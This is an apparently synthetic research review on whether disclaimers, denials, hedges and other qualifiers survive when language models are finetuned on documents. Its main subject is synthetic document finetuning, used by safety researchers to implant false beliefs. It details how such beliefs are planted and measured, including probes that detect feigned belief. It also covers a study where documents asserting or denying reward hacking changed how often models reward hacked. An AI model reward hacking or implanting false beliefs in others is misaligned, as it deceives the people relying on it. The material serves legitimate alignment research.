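# Designing document phrasing so that qualifiers survive finetuning

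## Qualifiers, finetuning on documents, and how belief is measured

A qualifier is any wording that changes how far a text commits itself to a claim. Denials, hedges such as "probably", attributions to a source, conditions and fictional labels are all qualifiers, and they are common in the text that large language models learn from. When developers finetune a model, meaning they train an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, the model can lose the qualifiers in those texts. In experiments with disclaimers, models finetuned on documents that called a claim false later stated the claim as fact. This problem is most relevant to synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Safety researchers use SDF to give a model a false belief and study how it then behaves.

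The epistemic status of a claim is whether a text presents it as true, false, uncertain, reported, conditional or invented. A qualifier survives finetuning if the model, when prompted about the claim without the document in its context, gives the claim the same status the document did.

### One claim written seven ways

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) used the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F (232°C), which later studies have kept as a test case. The usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). A writer can phrase the claim in at least seven ways.

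| Form | Example | What the writer commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The right oven temperature for a cake is 450°F. | The claim is true. |
| Denied | It is false that the right oven temperature for a cake is 450°F. | The claim is false. |
| Under a disclaimer | The article below is false. [Article:] The right oven temperature for a cake is 450°F. | The claim is false, provided the reader joins the two passages. |
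| Hedged | The right oven temperature for a cake may be 450°F. | The claim is possible. |
| Attributed | Marta says that the right oven temperature for a cake is 450°F. | Marta said so. |
| Conditional | If the butter is frozen, the right oven temperature for a cake is 450°F. | Frozen butter would make the claim true. |
| Fictional | In the novel, every baker knows that the right oven temperature for a cake is 450°F. | The claim is true in the story. |

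Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, split the meaning of such wording into evidence (where the information comes from) and commitment (how confident the speaker is). Commitment has three levels: full, partial and neutral support. The plain assertion gives the cake claim full support, and a denial gives full support to the opposite claim. A hedge gives partial support. For example, "may" presents 450°F as one possible temperature among others, whereas "has to be" would rule the others out. "Early results suggest" is also a hedge, because it indicates that the claim rests on limited evidence.

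Terms differ between authors. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) follows a tradition that reserves "hedge" for softeners such as "generally" and classifies "may" as epistemic uncertainty. Both weaken commitment to a claim, so one term can cover them.

An attribution assigns a claim to someone other than the writer. In *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017), "Peter affirmed P" presents P as certain for Peter but leaves the writer uncommitted. A belief report such as "Marta thinks that cakes need 450°F" likewise describes only Marta's view. Kolagar and Zarcone also list the "weasel", an attribution to nobody in particular ("Some note that..."). *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) tests whether language models can label who is committed to which claims. Its rules label explicit denials "false" and purely reported events "unknown", and give an intermediate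 label to events described with wording such as "might" or "suspected".

According to *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021), human readers tend to take a reported event as fact when it was likely in advance, or when the person reporting it has authority. Readers would therefore be more likely to believe the same sentence about 450°F from a professor of baking than from Marta, although the grammar doesn't commit the writer to the claim in either case.

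A conditional commits the writer to a link between the antecedent (the if-part) and the consequent (the then-part). In the terms of *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (2021), the sentence normally entails neither part. The writer of the frozen-butter sentence has not claimed that anyone's butter is frozen or that any actual cake needs 450°F.

Fictional labels and disclaimers often stand outside the sentence that contains the claim. A sentence about ovens in a novel may look like any other, and only the title page shows that the village it describes is invented. A disclaimer is a separate statement, usually before or after the text, that the content is false or invented, so the text itself can match a plain assertion word for word. Kolagar and Zarcone's taxonomy, which they apply to single words and phrases, includes neither device.

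### Training on a document and reading it in a prompt

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training compares these probabilities with the actual text. The next-token loss is the penalty for giving low probability to each actual next token, given the tokens before it. For a document of T tokens x₁ to x_T, the average loss is

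L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, ..., x_{t−1}), with the sum running over all positions t.

Suppose that "450" is one token and that the model gives it a probability of 1% after the words "the right oven temperature for a cake is". The penalty at that position is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. At a probability of 50%, it would be about 0.7. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on one batch of documents after another. The loss formula doesn't include whether a statement is true or how committed the writer is to it. A qualifier affects the loss only as more tokens to predict and as context for the tokens that follow.

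Most experiments on implanted beliefs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a finetuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The finetuned model multiplies by W + BA instead of the original weight matrix W. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the dimension they share is the rank. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers, while B and A at rank 64 together hold about one million. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, the main study of how deep implanted beliefs go, mostly trained at rank 64. Even rank 1 gave strong results when they ran ten passes over the documents instead of one.

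A model can also receive a document in its prompt (in context), with no change to its weights. It can then draw on every word of the document, including the qualifiers, as it answers. After finetuning, it has only its changed weights to draw on. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compared the two routes using the same information and found that models generalised differently. Finetuned models could fail at simple reversals of a relation in the training text, or at simple deductions from it, and in some cases models did better with the information in the prompt.

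The two routes also differ in whether the model can attribute a claim to the prompt, since a model that learned the claim from finetuning has no prompt to cite. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false claims into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In a test with 80 claims, the unmodified model went along with the claim in 30% of its answers, but in only 8% did it do so without naming the prompt as its source. In the rest of that 30%, it attributed the claim to the prompt, in effect saying "according to the facts provided".

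### The recipe for synthetic document finetuning

Slocum and colleagues built their recipe on the one from Wang and colleagues. It starts with a universe context, which is a several-paragraph description of an imagined world where the claim is true. The universe context supplies background, supporting reasoning and consequences, so that the documents agree on much more than the bare claim. In the cake-baking example, professional bakers preheat to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add olive oil, vinegar, boiling water and a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter. Before generating any documents, Wang and colleagues have a language model condense the universe context into key facts.

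For each key fact, the model lists types of document that might naturally mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It expands each type into specific ideas, drafts full documents from them, then critiques and revises each draft. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision raised belief substantially. They corrected this in June 2025. A bug had kept the universe context from the drafting model, so the early drafts sometimes contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision raised belief more modestly. This fits what Slocum and colleagues found when they revised poor drafts with different aims. Agreement with the universe context and direct reinforcement of its content made a large difference, and realism made little.

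The finished set has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and costs roughly $80 per claim to write with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Slocum and colleagues add 40,000 ordinary web texts from C4, a public collection, because a model trained only on the synthetic documents tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They also put a masked tag at the start of each synthetic document for the same reason. They finetune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on the mixture, using LoRA and the loss described above.

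Not all of these documents are necessary, since belief in the claim typically appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Variety also matters. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that needed the claim as one step in a longer chain of reasoning. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe runs at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that used about 9,600 longer documents and LoRA at rank 32. They left out the web texts in some experiments because they wanted the model to bring the claim up more readily.

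Ordinary SDF documents contain few qualifiers by design. In Sutradhar and Roger's version, a document may state the claim outright, assume it as background, mention it in passing or elaborate on it, and an editing pass then deletes hedging and any allusion to the truth. One of Slocum and colleagues' training texts, a synthetic chat, describes 450°F as "not a suggestion, but an established technical protocol". Results from the standard recipe therefore apply to asserted claims, and they serve as the baseline for any experiment with qualified documents.

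### How researchers score belief

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. Whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense is an open question, but the experiments do not depend on the answer.

The most direct test is to ask the model an open question, such as what temperature a home baker should choose for a sponge cake. A second language model compares the answer with descriptions of the false world and the real world, and judges which one it fits. A multiple-choice version offers 350°F and 450°F as options. In Wang and colleagues' most stringent test, the model sees the true and false universe contexts side by side and must reason about which is more likely to be true.

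Indirect tests measure whether a model uses a claim without asking about it. Slocum and colleagues had models write code for a smart oven or answer questions about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a chain of assumptions), such as the maintenance budget for bakery equipment, which depends on how fast ovens wear out and therefore on how hot they run. Such tests matter because a model can recall a claim without using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports early experiments in which SDF reliably produced the target belief under direct questions, but the belief often failed to show in tasks, a problem Højmark and Scheurer also encountered.

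Other tests pressure the model to give up the claim. In one, the experimenters tell the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from first principles. In another, they ask it to find the error in a passage that repeats the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the claim over four turns of debate.

A probe is a simple classifier that labels a sentence true or false from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the sentence. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 statements unrelated to the implanted claims. They counted a claim as implanted when the probe classed "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false. They also ran a harder test with an adversarial probe, which is trained on other implanted claims, some true and some false, and so might pick up whatever sets an implanted falsehood apart.

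A model that is only pretending to believe a claim can pass some of these tests. In *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct was given no finetuning, only a system prompt telling it to pretend that a false claim about honey was true. It scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' question tests, and at or near 100% with two of their stress tests added. Slocum and colleagues also prompted a model to pretend. It did well on open questions and multiple choice, but its score fell sharply when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, an instruction that SDF models mostly withstood. The two experiments used different claims, and their disagreement is a reason not to rely much on any single test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that finetuning does not make it easier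 to establish what a model believes, because researchers have to check an implanted belief with the same methods as any other belief, and role-play and sensitivity to context complicate the check in both cases.

The open-question test also scores hedges badly. Its judge decides whether an answer fits the false world, fits the real world, or is ambiguous, and Slocum and colleagues discard the ambiguous answers. That works for a denial, because a model that has learned the denial will describe the real world. But a model that has correctly learned a hedged sentence might answer "possibly 450°F, though the evidence is thin", which the judge would probably mark as ambiguous. If nine answers in ten were like this and the tenth stated 450°F flatly, the reported belief rate would be 100%. Attributed and conditional claims raise the same problem, so a test of whether qualifiers survive needs more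 scoring categories than true and false.

### Plausibility and depth of belief

How well SDF works depends heavily on what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 claims into four classes. The knowledge cutoff in the table is the date when a model's original training data ends.

| Class | Claims tested | Example | Conflict with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days. | None; the model has no data on the event. |
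| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | Contradicts training data, but not basic knowledge of the world. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Sounds plausible; contradicts world knowledge on inspection. |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Contradicts basic scientific or historical knowledge. |

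The cake claim is in the egregious class. Sorting claims into classes is a matter of judgement, but a measurement supports it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to the false multiple-choice options before finetuning accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their belief tests. The model's own ratings of plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

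Outside the egregious class, SDF implants claims well. The finetuned models used the claims in tasks and estimates, and mostly held to them when told to doubt them and when challenged in debate. Models given the claims only in the prompt also used them in tasks, but often abandoned them under the same pressure. Longer reasoning did not undo the training. When Slocum and colleagues let Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think for up to 1,200 tokens, it switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one trace it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Among open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models, with stronger prior knowledge,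 could be harder to convince.

Egregious claims take hold less firmly. A model finetuned on a false cubic law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but then identified it as the error in a passage it had to criticise. Egregious claims also need more distinct documents. One such claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. Belief in it on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when Slocum and colleagues cut the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same. The adversarial probes, which they ran on a smaller model, gave the strictest result. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. This does not prove that the model disbelieved those falsehoods, because a probe may respond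 to some quirk of machine-written text. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted claims to reduce that risk.

Prior knowledge also complicates any test of a qualifier. A model that still answers 350°F after training on denials of the cake claim may have learned the denial or may have kept what it already knew. Claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff make these easier to tell apart, because the model starts with no record of the event. A model that has learned the denial will say the event did not happen, which it would otherwise have no particular reason to say.

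## Disclaimers and denials

To teach a model that a claim is false, a writer can add a disclaimer to a text that asserts the claim or write sentences that deny it. A careful human reader learns the same thing from either. In training experiments, disclaimers have done little to stop models from learning plausible claims as true. The evidence on denials is thinner, and much of it comes from older models, other training methods, and documents about a model's own conduct. Mayne and colleagues named this failure "negation neglect" in a May 2026 paper that was not available for this report, so the experiments described here are by other groups.

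### Disclaimers on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues tested whether SDF would still work on a model that could tell its training documents were false. They used their standard method but added a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. The short version was one sentence describing the text as synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The long version also summarized the universe context and identified its false parts. For the cake claim, such a disclaimer would identify the 450°F figure as false before the recipe began.

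Both disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible classes. Slocum and colleagues then tried a warning that was harder to overlook, a label that read "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", but it worked no better. They also moved the warnings into synthetic chats, in case models treat conversations more critically than documents, and trained on both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. A warning at the start of the user's message lowered belief slightly more than one at the start of the reply, but again only for egregious claims. The only wording that prevented belief in plausible claims was an instruction, in the system prompt of each training chat, to pretend that they were true.

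The models understood the disclaimers. When Slocum and colleagues asked them whether the documents were trustworthy, they easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. Even without disclaimers, the original Llama 3.3 70B rated the synthetic documents on most topics as highly artificial, yet it still learned the claims when trained on them. Telling models about SDF in general did not reduce belief either. In one test, the researchers finetuned a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique, and then on the false documents. In another, they put the blog post in the system prompt of a model that had already learned a false claim. The researchers leave open whether models don't use their ability to spot falsehoods during training, or do use it and absorb the claims anyway.

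The drop in belief for egregious claims may only mean that the disclaimers weakened the new claims enough for the models to rely on prior knowledge, not that the models learned from the disclaimers that the claims were false. The disclaimers did not help for events after the knowledge cutoff, where the models had no prior knowledge to rely on.

### Disclaimers before and after the text

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) compared documents with and without disclaimers on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as a baseline for a method that alters the training gradient. In the disclaimer condition, each document began and ended with a strongly worded warning.

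The experiment covered four sets of claims. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. For these two, Penman trained the model for 656 steps on roughly 10,000 documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary texts. The other two sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented entities. Penman trained a separate model on each novelist or entity for 20 steps at ten times the learning rate, using only a paragraph and five paraphrases of it.

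A judge model sorted the answers into four categories. "Absorbed" answers present the claim as true or merely build on it, for example by inventing opening hours for the dentist's practice. "Resisted" answers are coherent and treat the content as false. The third category is for answers that resist and also name the stated source of the content, which matters only when the training supplies such a source. The fourth is for incoherent output. GPT-5.5 judged the long runs using a separate rubric for each question, because a generic prompt had missed indirect signs of belief. The original Qwen3-8B, a weaker judge, judged the short runs.

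| Claims | Resisted, no disclaimer | Resisted, disclaimers at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeran's Olympic win | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Invented dentist | 0.30 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 24 invented novelists | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 50 invented entities | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

Averaged over the four sets, models resisted in about 9% of answers with disclaimers and 15% without. This does not mean that disclaimers made models less resistant, because the whole difference comes from the dentist set, where the score without disclaimers is very uncertain. Disclaimers seem to have helped only on the 50 invented entities, by five percentage points.

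The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals across runs that presented the documents in different orders. They don't cover variation across other claims, questions or models. In the long runs, Penman asked only five questions every five training steps and averaged the last 13 rounds, so the "± 0.00" for the dentist means that the runs agreed on those five questions.

A low resisted score does not necessarily mean a high rate of belief, since incoherent answers count as neither. Penman also gives no resisted score for Qwen3-8B before finetuning. The original model had no training documents about the dentist, but it might still accept the premise of a question that takes the practice for granted. How the answers changed during training is more informative. With or without disclaimers, they began close to the original model's neutral answers and moved towards belief as the models were trained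 on more documents, and the disclaimers did little to slow this shift.

Penman's test is only partly independent of the work of Mayne and colleagues because the Sheeran and dentist documents came from them, though the novelists and the other entities were new. The results broadly agree with those of Slocum and colleagues, even though the models differ in size by a factor of almost nine and the disclaimers differ in wording and position. The two sets of results may disagree about far-fetched claims, since disclaimers did not increase resistance to the claim that Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal. This could be because a smaller model has less prior knowledge.

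### Denials inside the sentence

A disclaimer is a small part of a document that otherwise asserts the claim. The short disclaimer from Slocum and colleagues is 16 words long, followed by about 500 tokens of text that all treat the claim as true. A document can instead deny the claim in its own sentences, for example by stating that bakers do not preheat to 450°F, that a sponge baked at that temperature burns on the outside, and that the recipe that recommended it was a misprint. The supporting detail then agrees with the denial, and no passage asserts the claim for the model to learn.

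Current models can usually read negated sentences correctly. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged negated statements about geography perfectly, before any training as assistants. Some models still make mistakes, since *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) improved comprehension in models of up to 3 billion parameters with extra training on negation. But misreading "not" is unlikely to have caused the failures in Qwen3-8B.

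Learning from negated sentences is a separate problem, and researchers first studied it in BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) trained BERT from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of "is" and "is not" sentences. The adjectives came in opposite pairs, so a model that had learned "x is good" could work out "x is not bad". BERT reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen, including negative ones, but only about 20% of the unseen sentences that followed from them. When they then trained it to label sentences true or false, it reached 100% on unseen sentences, so BERT could learn negation when the training task required it.

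*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) tests more directly whether a model learns a denial as a denial. The experimenters trained BERT on random facts, some affirmative and some negated, then inserted or removed the "not". In 38% of cases, BERT tended to predict the same completion with and without it. Both experiments used short template sentences and a model far weaker than current ones, so they give little idea of how often a current model would make the same mistake.

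Newer models fail more completely under model editing, which alters a small set of weights to change a single fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one example, about a French actress, they made the edit with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The edited models consistently answered "English". They gave the same answer after an affirmative edit, even when the question contained "not". All nine editing methods failed on such negated questions across four datasets.

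The design of these methods explains much of the failure. They select one position in the sentence, usually the last token of the subject, which here is "Darrieux". They then look for a small change Δ to a weight matrix W that minimises

‖(W + Δ)k − m‖,

where k is the model's internal state at that position and m is a state that leads it to output "English". These models read from left to right, so they compute k before they reach "is" or "is not", and k is identical for both sentences. The edit links the name to the language, and the "not" has almost no way to influence it. Finetuning on documents has no such restriction, because it trains on every token, including those that come after "not". The editing result therefore says little about long documents full of consistent denials. It is more relevant to a short denial that does little except put a name and a false answer side by side.

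None of these experiments trained a current chat model on thousands of varied documents that deny a claim about the world. The experiment closest in scale concerned claims about a model's behaviour.

### Documents that deny misconduct

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied whether training a model on descriptions of a behavior changes that behavior in the model. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. In one test, a model had to write a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, and the review counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the features or played down reported problems.

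The researchers, who worked with Anthropic's alignment team, wrote two sets of synthetic documents about Claude, the company's model. One set stated that Claude "will NEVER reward hack", and the other stated that it always does when given the chance. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. The researchers finetuned several pretrained models on one set or the other. In one of the most capable models, labelled XL, reward hacking fell from 4.7% to 3.5% of responses after the denials and rose to 9.1% after the assertions. In a Haiku model, it fell from 4.1% to 2.9% after the denials and rose to 7.2% after the assertions. The denials reduced reward hacking in every model except the smallest, which often failed to give a coherent answer.

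Both sets of documents used words related to reward hacking about equally often. If the models had learned only to associate Claude with reward hacking, the denials should have increased reward hacking too. The models must therefore have learned something about whether the documents affirmed or denied that Claude reward hacks. This is the best evidence here that a negative can survive finetuning when the documents state it throughout.

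However, some or all of the improvement could come from positive statements in the same documents rather than the denials. These statements were that Claude aims to fulfil the user's intent above all else, and that doing so is the most efficient way to earn reward. The statement about reward also seems to have had a side effect. After training on the denials, reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2% of responses in the XL model. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents that discussed maximising reward in order to argue that following the user's intent achieves it. An argument supporting a denial can therefore introduce an idea that the writer did not want the model to learn.

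The effects were small, and Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary. The reduction persisted after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but not after supervised finetuning on conversations.

A later, informal replication used Qwen3-32B and documents claiming that Qwen reward hacks either more or less than other models. It measured political sycophancy, meaning how far the model adapts its political answers to the user's stated views. When a short system prompt identified the model as Qwen, sycophancy rose after the "more" documents and fell after the "less" documents. It stayed about the same when the prompt identified the model as Claude. With a long Qwen prompt or no system prompt, the two sets of documents led to similar results. The "less" documents also compared Qwen with other models rather than denying that it reward hacks.

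Claims about a model's conduct might behave differently from claims about the world, partly because training can make a claim about conduct true. A model finetuned on a description of itself can start to act as described, whereas documents about ovens don't change how cakes bake. The tests also measure different things. Hu and colleagues counted reward hacks, and a model can commit fewer of them without having learned to state as fact that Claude never reward hacks.

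The denials also agreed with what the models already did, since the XL and Haiku models reward hacked in fewer than 5% of responses before finetuning, whereas almost all of the text in the disclaimer experiments pushed the model away from its starting point. Finally, a denial of misconduct implies what to do instead, which is to follow the user's intent, but a bare denial that Sheeran won the 100 metres doesn't identify the actual winner.

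### Corrections that supply the true fact

A correction fills that gap by replacing the false statement with a true one. Tian and Rizoiu tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) with Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and that 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

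The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up less than 2% of the training tokens. Each condition had three training runs, and each finished model answered 12 questions about the fires, none of which stated the claim. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text. The difference between the last two results is too small to interpret.

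The corrected posts were less successful at teaching the true number. Models trained on them gave a wrong count of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, compared with 17 after the false posts, and often reported 14 people instead of 24. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately. Passages that described arrests for arson led to arrest claims in 58% of answers when they gave the true count of 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Passages that described charges led to no arrest claims, even with the inflated count. The models learned the relationship the sentences stated, whether or not they retained the figure. The study did not test the false posts with a disclaimer, so it does not compare rewriting a text with labelling it.

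Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, collected 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, marked each as false and trained models to respond with the correction. These examples made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was truthful questions and answers. Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters rejected an average of 76% of new false claims, up from 46%. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of false health claims and about 65% of false claims about politics and science.

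The training examples of Raza and colleagues train the model to reply to a false claim with a correction, whereas a false document with a disclaimer trains it to write the false document itself. They measured how models respond when someone puts a false claim to them, but did not check whether the models had absorbed the claims in the training set. They also compared the trained models only with the original ones, not with a model trained on the truthful questions alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the corrections.

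A correction can also fail because it comes after the model has learned the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then retrained it on the true ones. The retrained model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. They also tested it in a game it had not trained on. The model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick the capital from eight cities. The rule picked correctly only 11% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 88% for a model that had the same retraining but had never seen the false capitals.

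The model scored above 80% in the game before the correction, but afterwards its yes-or-no answers carried almost no information. The old belief did not cause this loss, since the rule chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The loss was this severe when the false statements had replaced the true ones in the first round of training, but when both had appeared together, the correction lowered the score only from 89% to 83%.

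## Why training can drop a qualifier, and what changing the training signal does

A model can recognise a disclaimer when asked about it and still learn the text below it as fact, partly because the next-token loss has no term for whether a text is true. Researchers have suggested several more specific explanations, but no experiment has cleanly separated them. In-context distillation and Penman's Goggles, two methods that add a different training signal, have taught a model to treat the content of its training documents as invented.

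### The loss, token by token

Suppose that 20 tokens of a typical 500-token SDF document are a disclaimer, d, and the other 480 are an article, c, that asserts the claim. The disclaimer is then 4% of the document, and the average loss splits into two sums:

L = −(1/500) · [ Σ log p(dᵢ | d₁, ..., dᵢ₋₁) + Σ log p(cⱼ | d, c₁, ..., cⱼ₋₁) ]

The left-hand sum runs over the disclaimer tokens and the right-hand sum over the article tokens. Training makes the model better at writing the disclaimer and at writing the article that follows it. A model could do both perfectly without rejecting the claim, because the loss doesn't depend on how the model later answers questions about ovens.

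The disclaimer's 4% share also shrinks during training. To predict a token, the model scores every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the training signal as an arrow from the model's predicted probabilities to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of p, training pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p, so a token that already had a probability near 1 gets almost no push.

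Suppose a 500-token document includes a 20-token disclaimer, and every token starts at a probability of 20%. Each token's score gets a push equal to one minus its probability, or 0.8, so the disclaimer receives 16 of the 400 units, or 4%. If every document opens with the same disclaimer, the model soon memorizes it. Once each disclaimer token reaches a probability of 99%, the disclaimer receives only 0.2 units. The rest of the text differs between documents, so if its tokens are still at about 20%, they receive 384 units, and the disclaimer's share falls to about 0.05%. These numbers are made up, and equal pushes on two scores need not change the weights equally, but the share of any disclaimer that stays the same will shrink in this way. Rewording the disclaimer in every document would keep its share higher, although the extra training would mostly teach the model to write disclaimers.

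Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) showed in *New News* that a model learns little from text it can already predict. They wrote 75 news items, most of them invented, such as the definition of a new operation called "addiplication" as (x + y) · y. They had Qwen 2.5 models write questions and answers about each item, then finetuned the models on this data. This worked well, but when each training example began with a short conversation that stated the news, the models learned almost nothing. They call this contextual shadowing. They suggest that having the news in context made the answers easy to predict, which left little for training to add.

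Spelling out the false claims in a disclaimer does not always protect a model in the same way. Slocum and colleagues used a long disclaimer that did this, and models still learned the plausible claims. One possible reason is that a 500-token article contains far more detail than a model can predict from a summary.

### Three models that fit the same documents

The disclaimer could still affect what the model learns from the article tokens, because the model predicts each of them with the disclaimer in its context. It might learn to expect 450°F only after a disclaimer. But the loss would be the same if it learned to expect 450°F with or without one, as three imaginary models illustrate.

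| What the model learned | Probability of "450" after the disclaimer | Probability of "450" without it | Answer to a question about cakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, always | 90% | 90% | 450°F |
| The claim, given the disclaimer | 90% | 1% | 350°F |
| That the claim is false | 90% | 1% | 350°F; the 450°F figure is false |

Every training document includes the disclaimer, so the loss depends only on the probabilities in the second column, where all three models agree. The models therefore have the same loss, and the data alone don't determine which one training produces. This argument is based on the form of the loss, not on an experiment. It explains why the wrong outcome is possible, but not why it is so common.

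The qualifier has survived only in the model that learned the claim is false. A model that learned the claim "given the disclaimer" has kept its old belief about cakes. If the document were about an invented dentist, that model would have no earlier belief about the dentist and might answer a question about the practice as if it existed.

Since the data do not settle the outcome, it depends on where the model starts and how training changes it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much a piece of added text leaves for the model to learn. The paper analyses inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training prompt that explicitly asks for the behaviour they do not want the model to pick up. Adapted to documents, its measure is

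A = log p₀(c | s) − log p₀(c),

where p₀ is the model before finetuning, c is the article and s is the added text. When A is large, the added text already accounts for the article, so training has less reason to build the article's content into the weights. The paper derives this for training on preferences between responses, so applying it to documents is an analogy.

A warning that an article is false does little to help a model predict which falsehood it contains. If the warning raised the probability of "450" from 1% to 2%, the penalty on that token would fall only from 4.6 to 3.9. An instruction to act as if cakes bake at 450°F might raise the probability to 90% and cut the penalty to 0.1. This would fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that an instruction to pretend was the only wording that kept models from believing plausible claims.

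Researchers can also choose data that favour a conditional reading. Sutradhar and Roger did this to train a model that would believe whatever fact its prompt contained. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 10,000 facts, with 200 to 500 documents per fact, and put the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They masked the tag's tokens from the loss. They also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers, using no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. Some documents were about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of false text.

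The model learned to rely on the tag. Sutradhar and Roger put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model's answers used them without citing the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The standard SDF recipe also puts a masked tag before each document, yet models trained with it state the claim when the prompt has no tag. This is probably because the standard tag is always the same and doesn't help predict the text that follows, whereas Sutradhar and Roger's tag states the fact. Copying from their tag lowers the loss on every document, while memorising any one fact helps with only a few hundred. Their belief tests used new facts, so the tests don't show how far the model also learned to use the training facts without a tag.

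### Token share, association and missing conclusions

Penman guesses that models neglect a disclaimer because it makes up so few of the document's tokens. The calculation above makes this plausible, but token share cannot be the whole explanation. Sutradhar and Roger's tag had no share of the loss and still controlled the model's answers. The long disclaimer from Slocum and colleagues had a larger share than their one-sentence version but did no better on plausible claims. The direct test would be to change the share while keeping the wording the same, which neither experiment did.

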